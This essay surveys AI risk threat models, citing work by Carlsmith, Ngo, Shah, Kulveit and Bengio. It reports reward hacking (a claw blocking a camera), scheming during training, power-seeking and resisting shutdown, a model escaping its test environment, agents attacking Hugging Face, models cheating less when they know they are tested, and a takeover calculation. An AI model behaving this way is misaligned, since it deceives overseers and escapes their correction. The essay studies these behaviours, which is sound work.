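Misuse requires only a person with a harmful aim and a system that can help. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the attacker supplies the goal, and the model may only follow instructions. A sudden rise in ability would give defenders less time to prepare, but a gradual rise would also make new attacks possible.

Accidents require a system that makes mistakes and people who rely on it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. When its view was upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A similar failure in a vehicle could kill someone even if the vehicle was not pursuing anything harmful. The random errors that Hägele and colleagues measured could cause such accidents.

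Harm can also come from a badly specified objective, when developers reward something other than what they want. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, people judged from a camera image whether a claw had grasped a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to have succeeded. It needed no long-range plan and no knowledge that people were judging it. A more capable system can find more ways to exploit a faulty reward, and one rewarded for trading profits might manipulate the market illegally.

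The last threat model without unintended goals concerns society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost everything, that dependence could end:

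1. Firms that replace their staff with AI outcompete firms that do not.
2. People earn a smaller share of income, so their spending has less influence on what the economy produces.
3. Governments that raise most of their taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.
4. AI-driven firms use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

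"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The paper argues that this requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. People might remain well off while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

The argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share. The argument also assumes that voters fail to use their power over taxes and ownership before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because economic and political influence reinforce each other, but they don't estimate how likely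 it is.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and the agent with the coloured spheres is an example. It was rewarded only for visiting the spheres in the right order. During training, a second player visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. In the test, the second player went in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles, even though it could observe the penalties it kept receiving.

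According to Shah and colleagues, a system's goal has misgeneralised if, in a new situation, the system has the abilities that the intended task requires but its behaviour fits some other task instead. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything, so it covers a mistake by Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed Gopher ten arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

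Another of their experiments shows how much the training data affects an agent's behavior. An agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. One version trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. A version trained in games of 100 steps, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

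An agent that collects too many shields is harmless. Ngo and colleagues describe how the same kind of error could become dangerous:

1. Human judges reward what looks good to them, so a goal such as being convincing can earn more reward than being truthful.
2. The model learns to plan towards a goal of this kind.
3. The goal turns out to be broad, meaning that it applies over long periods and in unfamiliar situations.
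4. Money, influence and staying switched on would help with many broad goals, so the model seeks them.

The third step is the least certain. Ngo and colleagues support it by pointing out that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, so it had learned something broader than its training examples. But following instructions in French is a small extension of training compared with pursuing an aim for years in situations that training never covered.

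Ngo and colleagues do not say that networks acquire such goals at a critical size. They expect planning to become more common because it is useful and because developers will choose architectures and tasks that favour it. In their account, capability matters because a better model of the world makes a planner with the wrong goal more effective at reaching it.

### Deception during training

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined a more specific danger. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He lists three requirements:

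- The model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the episode, the period over which training pushes it to get good results.
- It expects that performing well now will give it, or other AI systems, more power later.

A model has no reason to scheme if its only goal is to finish today's programming task. But if its goal is for a certain company to dominate its industry for decades, it might behave well during training so that training doesn't change this goal, and then act on it after release.

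Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that a great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, if scheming works, while the other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. Training might therefore produce one of the many goals that motivate scheming. But training does not pick goals at random, and Carlsmith also describes pressures against scheming. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which may lower performance. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward.

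Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he called a gut estimate. It applies to a model that is already coherently goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and has trained on long and varied real-world tasks. Carlsmith says that assuming goal-directedness is not innocuous. If only 40% of advanced models met all his conditions, the estimate would imply that about 10% of advanced models would both meet them and scheme.

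### The assumptions compared

The table gives the least that each threat model needs. "Sudden threshold" means a complexity threshold for goals, self-knowledge or autonomy.

| Threat model | Long-range planning | Goals nobody intended | Self-knowledge | Consciousness | Sudden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No | No | No | No | No |
| Accidents | No | No | No | No | No |
| Badly specified objective | No | No | No | No | No |
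| Wrongly generalised goals that lead to power-seeking | Yes | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Deception during training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. The entry for the claw is "no" because the claw did what the reward favoured, and the threat model doesn't require it to have a lasting aim. But one could say that the claw had a goal nobody intended, since nobody wanted it to block the camera. If training on a faulty reward also taught a model to deceive people in unrelated situations, that case would belong under wrongly generalised goals.

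Power-seeking requires long-range planning, but goal misgeneralisation in general does not. The agent that collected shields could do so one step at a time. A system that acquires money or computers to use later must predict how they will help.

Versions of the argument differ in how much self-knowledge they assume a system needs to seek power. In his earlier report on power-seeking, Carlsmith requires "strategic awareness", which includes knowing roughly what would happen if people tried to switch the system off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a more specific precondition, that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. A system would need this knowledge to behave well only in training, but not to openly seize computing power.

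Consciousness could affect how people ought to treat advanced systems, which Carlsmith thinks might deserve moral concern. It would not change his argument about whether they might seek power.

Alignment threat models do not assume a sudden threshold, even though a deceptive system might change its behaviour abruptly. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.2. It will cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 20%. If its abilities improve gradually and the chance rises from 15% to 25%, the system will suddenly stop cooperating. Its goal was there all along, so the example does not require a goal to appear at a critical size.

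Ngo and colleagues cite the examples of sudden abilities that Wei and colleagues collected to argue that new properties could appear with little warning, so researchers should analyse risks early. If abilities rose gradually instead, there would be more time to respond, but the path from a wrong goal to power-seeking would be the same.

### Carlsmith's argument in numbers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern systems that make and carry out plans, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

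| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
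| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had already warned that the result was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

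A complexity threshold could enter the argument at the second premise, because that premise explains why planning agents would exist. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect them. Planning is useful for work that people want done, such as running a business or a scientific experiment. Training a general planner may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, even those that do not require planning. Planning might also develop as a by-product in a sophisticated system built to do something else, such as predict text.

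Carlsmith puts the most weight on the usefulness of planning agents, and says he would find it a substantial comfort if they turned out not to be especially useful. In his by-product argument, he suggests that planning could appear because it helps a system do well at the task its developers are optimising it for. This is closer to a complexity-threshold argument, but it still relies on training, and he gives no critical size at which planning would appear.

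Suppose someone used a complexity-threshold argument to prove that every sufficiently large system becomes a planning agent. The probability of the second premise would rise to 100%, but the total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%. If goals that arose this way were also hard to control, the probability of the third premise might rise too. At 80%, it would bring the total to 12.8%.

As of December 2026, the leading developers train and sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which gives the second premise most of the support that such a proof would provide. The harder questions in Carlsmith's argument are now whether people can control these agents' objectives and whether people would correct failures in time.

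### Why developers turn tools into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. A tool in this sense calculates which action would best achieve some result and reports it to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action itself.

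Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this separation will not last, mostly because of what people want rather than what the AIs want. People would rather have a task done for them than get good advice on how to do it, and companies and armies that use agents will outcompete those that do not.

One of Gwern's reasons is speed. If a person's decisions take up a share h of the time in a process, improving everything else can speed the process up by at most a factor of 1/h. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast while that person stays involved. If the program's own half becomes ten times faster, the person accounts for about 91% of the new total time. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets better.

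Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that can choose its own actions can decide which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. It can also act as a tool by reporting its answer and taking no other action. So the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

The argument about speed has held up better than the argument about learning. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing actions. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has since improved them considerably, which supports part of Gwern's argument about learning. In both arguments, agents appear because someone benefits from building them.

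### Yudkowsky and Soares on wanting

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training for success on hard tasks produces something like wanting. By this they mean that a system keeps steering towards a result when circumstances change. Their argument does not depend on whether the system feels anything.

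*The Road to Wanting*, in the book's online supplement, approaches wanting through simpler devices, starting with a thermostat, which keeps a room within a narrow range of temperatures. A thermostat does not predict the consequences of its actions, search for better actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer gets stuck, it carries on as before. Adding prediction, search and learning produces a system that can get around obstacles its designers did not foresee.

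According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training adds these abilities because they help a system succeed at hard tasks. A system that gives up at the first obstacle fails more often, so training strengthens whatever made it persist in other attempts. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It also says that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are deliberately making them into agents because customers and investors want agents.

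This is a claim about training. As a model learns to succeed on harder and longer tasks, training reinforces persistence, and wanting increases by degrees from the thermostat upwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect drive to appear even if nobody asks for it, because training selects for it. Their conclusion sounds like that of a complexity-threshold argument, but they would have much less reason to expect drive in a very large network trained only on tasks that required no persistence.

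There is good evidence that AI agents persist at assigned tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 overcame many obstacles to score well on a benchmark. It is harder to show that training for persistence also produces aims that last beyond the task, or that conflict with what people want across many situations. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is evidence against a simple increase in ruthlessness, unless the model recognised the tests or had no need to cheat. To settle this, researchers would need evidence about what capable agents do when cheating would help them and they have no reason to suspect a test.

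### Doubts about strong goals and loss of control

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to spread. They argue that the danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power people give it. They expect that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. They recommend familiar safety measures, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shutdown, which can help even if a system's goals are wrong.

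*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes several of these claims. It argues that advanced AI will spread quickly and that control without alignment will not be enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour in small jobs reliably predicts good behaviour in large ones. It usually does if the system is honest but clumsy, but not if the system behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it.

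Recent evidence partly supports both sides. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when its prompt revealed that the task was measuring its behaviour, which shows that a test can misrepresent a model even if the model has no long-term plan. The July 2026 attack shows that an environment meant to contain agents can fail. But both problems were discovered, and engineers can improve tests and barriers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It is still uncertain whether they can do so faster than agents improve.

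Katja Grace questioned the assumption about goals more directly in her 2022 essay "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". She pointed out that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that a system may need less of it to be useful than to be dangerous. A program that books travel has to compare flights, detect cancellations and rebook, but it can do this well without having goals for what happens after the trip or trying to control the airline. Commercial pressure might produce many systems like this and few that pursue a single aim across every situation.

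Grace's point weakens any argument that infers directly from an agent's usefulness that it will seek power. It is less reassuring about agents that companies train to run a business or a research programme for months, because money, influence and continued operation help with that work. Ngo and colleagues also expect broad goals to be more likely when developers train directly on such tasks.

Carlsmith credits Grace with another objection, which applies to scheming. Once a model is performing well for strategic reasons, its behaviour in training is the same whatever its long-term goal. Training then doesn't favour one goal over another, so the goal may drift. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, because its good behaviour might benefit only a successor with different aims. Carlsmith thinks this could be a serious problem for schemers unless models with different goals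 cooperate.

### Capable systems without goals

If goals come from training and use, developers could try to build a highly capable system without them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would learn to explain what people say and do instead of imitating them. Given a politician's promise, for example, it would estimate how likely the promise was to be sincere, while a text predictor might continue the speech.

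Scientist AI could help researchers form hypotheses and choose experiments. It could also act as a safeguard for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms. The system would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set.

The Scientist AI proposal makes sense only if scale alone, whether in parameters, data or computation, does not create goals. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. If every sufficiently large system acquired goals, more computing power would eventually make Scientist AI dangerous, however its developers trained it.

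Bengio and colleagues do not assume that their system would remain free of goals. A predictor rewarded for accurate predictions about the real world might learn to influence events to make its predictions come true. To prevent this, they would keep the training objective separate from the system's effects on the world. They would also ask the system about imagined situations in which it does not exist or cannot affect anything, and avoid persistent memory that could carry a plan from one question to the next. These precautions all concern how people train and use the system, and none of them limits its size.

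By Gwern's argument, the plan might fail if someone repeatedly asked Scientist AI which action would make the most money and connected its answers to software that carries them out. The combination would be an agent even if the predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to stop dangerous actions, but this protects people only if those who run agents choose to use it. Carlsmith's by-product argument also raises a technical doubt, because a system might answer difficult questions better if it planned its own reasoning. Planning how to answer a question is very different from planning to change the world, but researchers would have to check that the first did not lead to the second.

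### If goals stay shallow or unstable

Scheming requires a goal that survives training and still guides the model after release. It would therefore be much less likely if future models had only shallow goals, which last for a single task, or unstable ones, which change with the wording of a prompt. Such models would also be less likely to seek power for years in pursuit of a wrongly generalised goal.

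Power-seeking within a task would still be possible. For example, Russell's coffee robot could seek power to deliver the coffee, even though its goal ends with the delivery. Carlsmith similarly argues that models that want only the reward for the current episode could deceive people or try to escape to earn it, if the episode is long enough.

Misuse would remain just as serious if models had unstable goals, since the attacker supplies a lasting goal and can restate it whenever the model loses track. Badly specified objectives would still reward the wrong behaviour, and the instability could make accidents more frequent. Gradual loss of human influence would continue, because it depends on competition between firms and between states, whose aims do not have to be stored in a model.

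Even a model with no lasting goal of its own can be part of a system that has one. A company can write a goal into an agent's instructions, keep the agent's plans in a memory file and restart it every morning. The goal persists for as long as the company keeps running the agent, and the model only has to pursue it competently for one day at a time.
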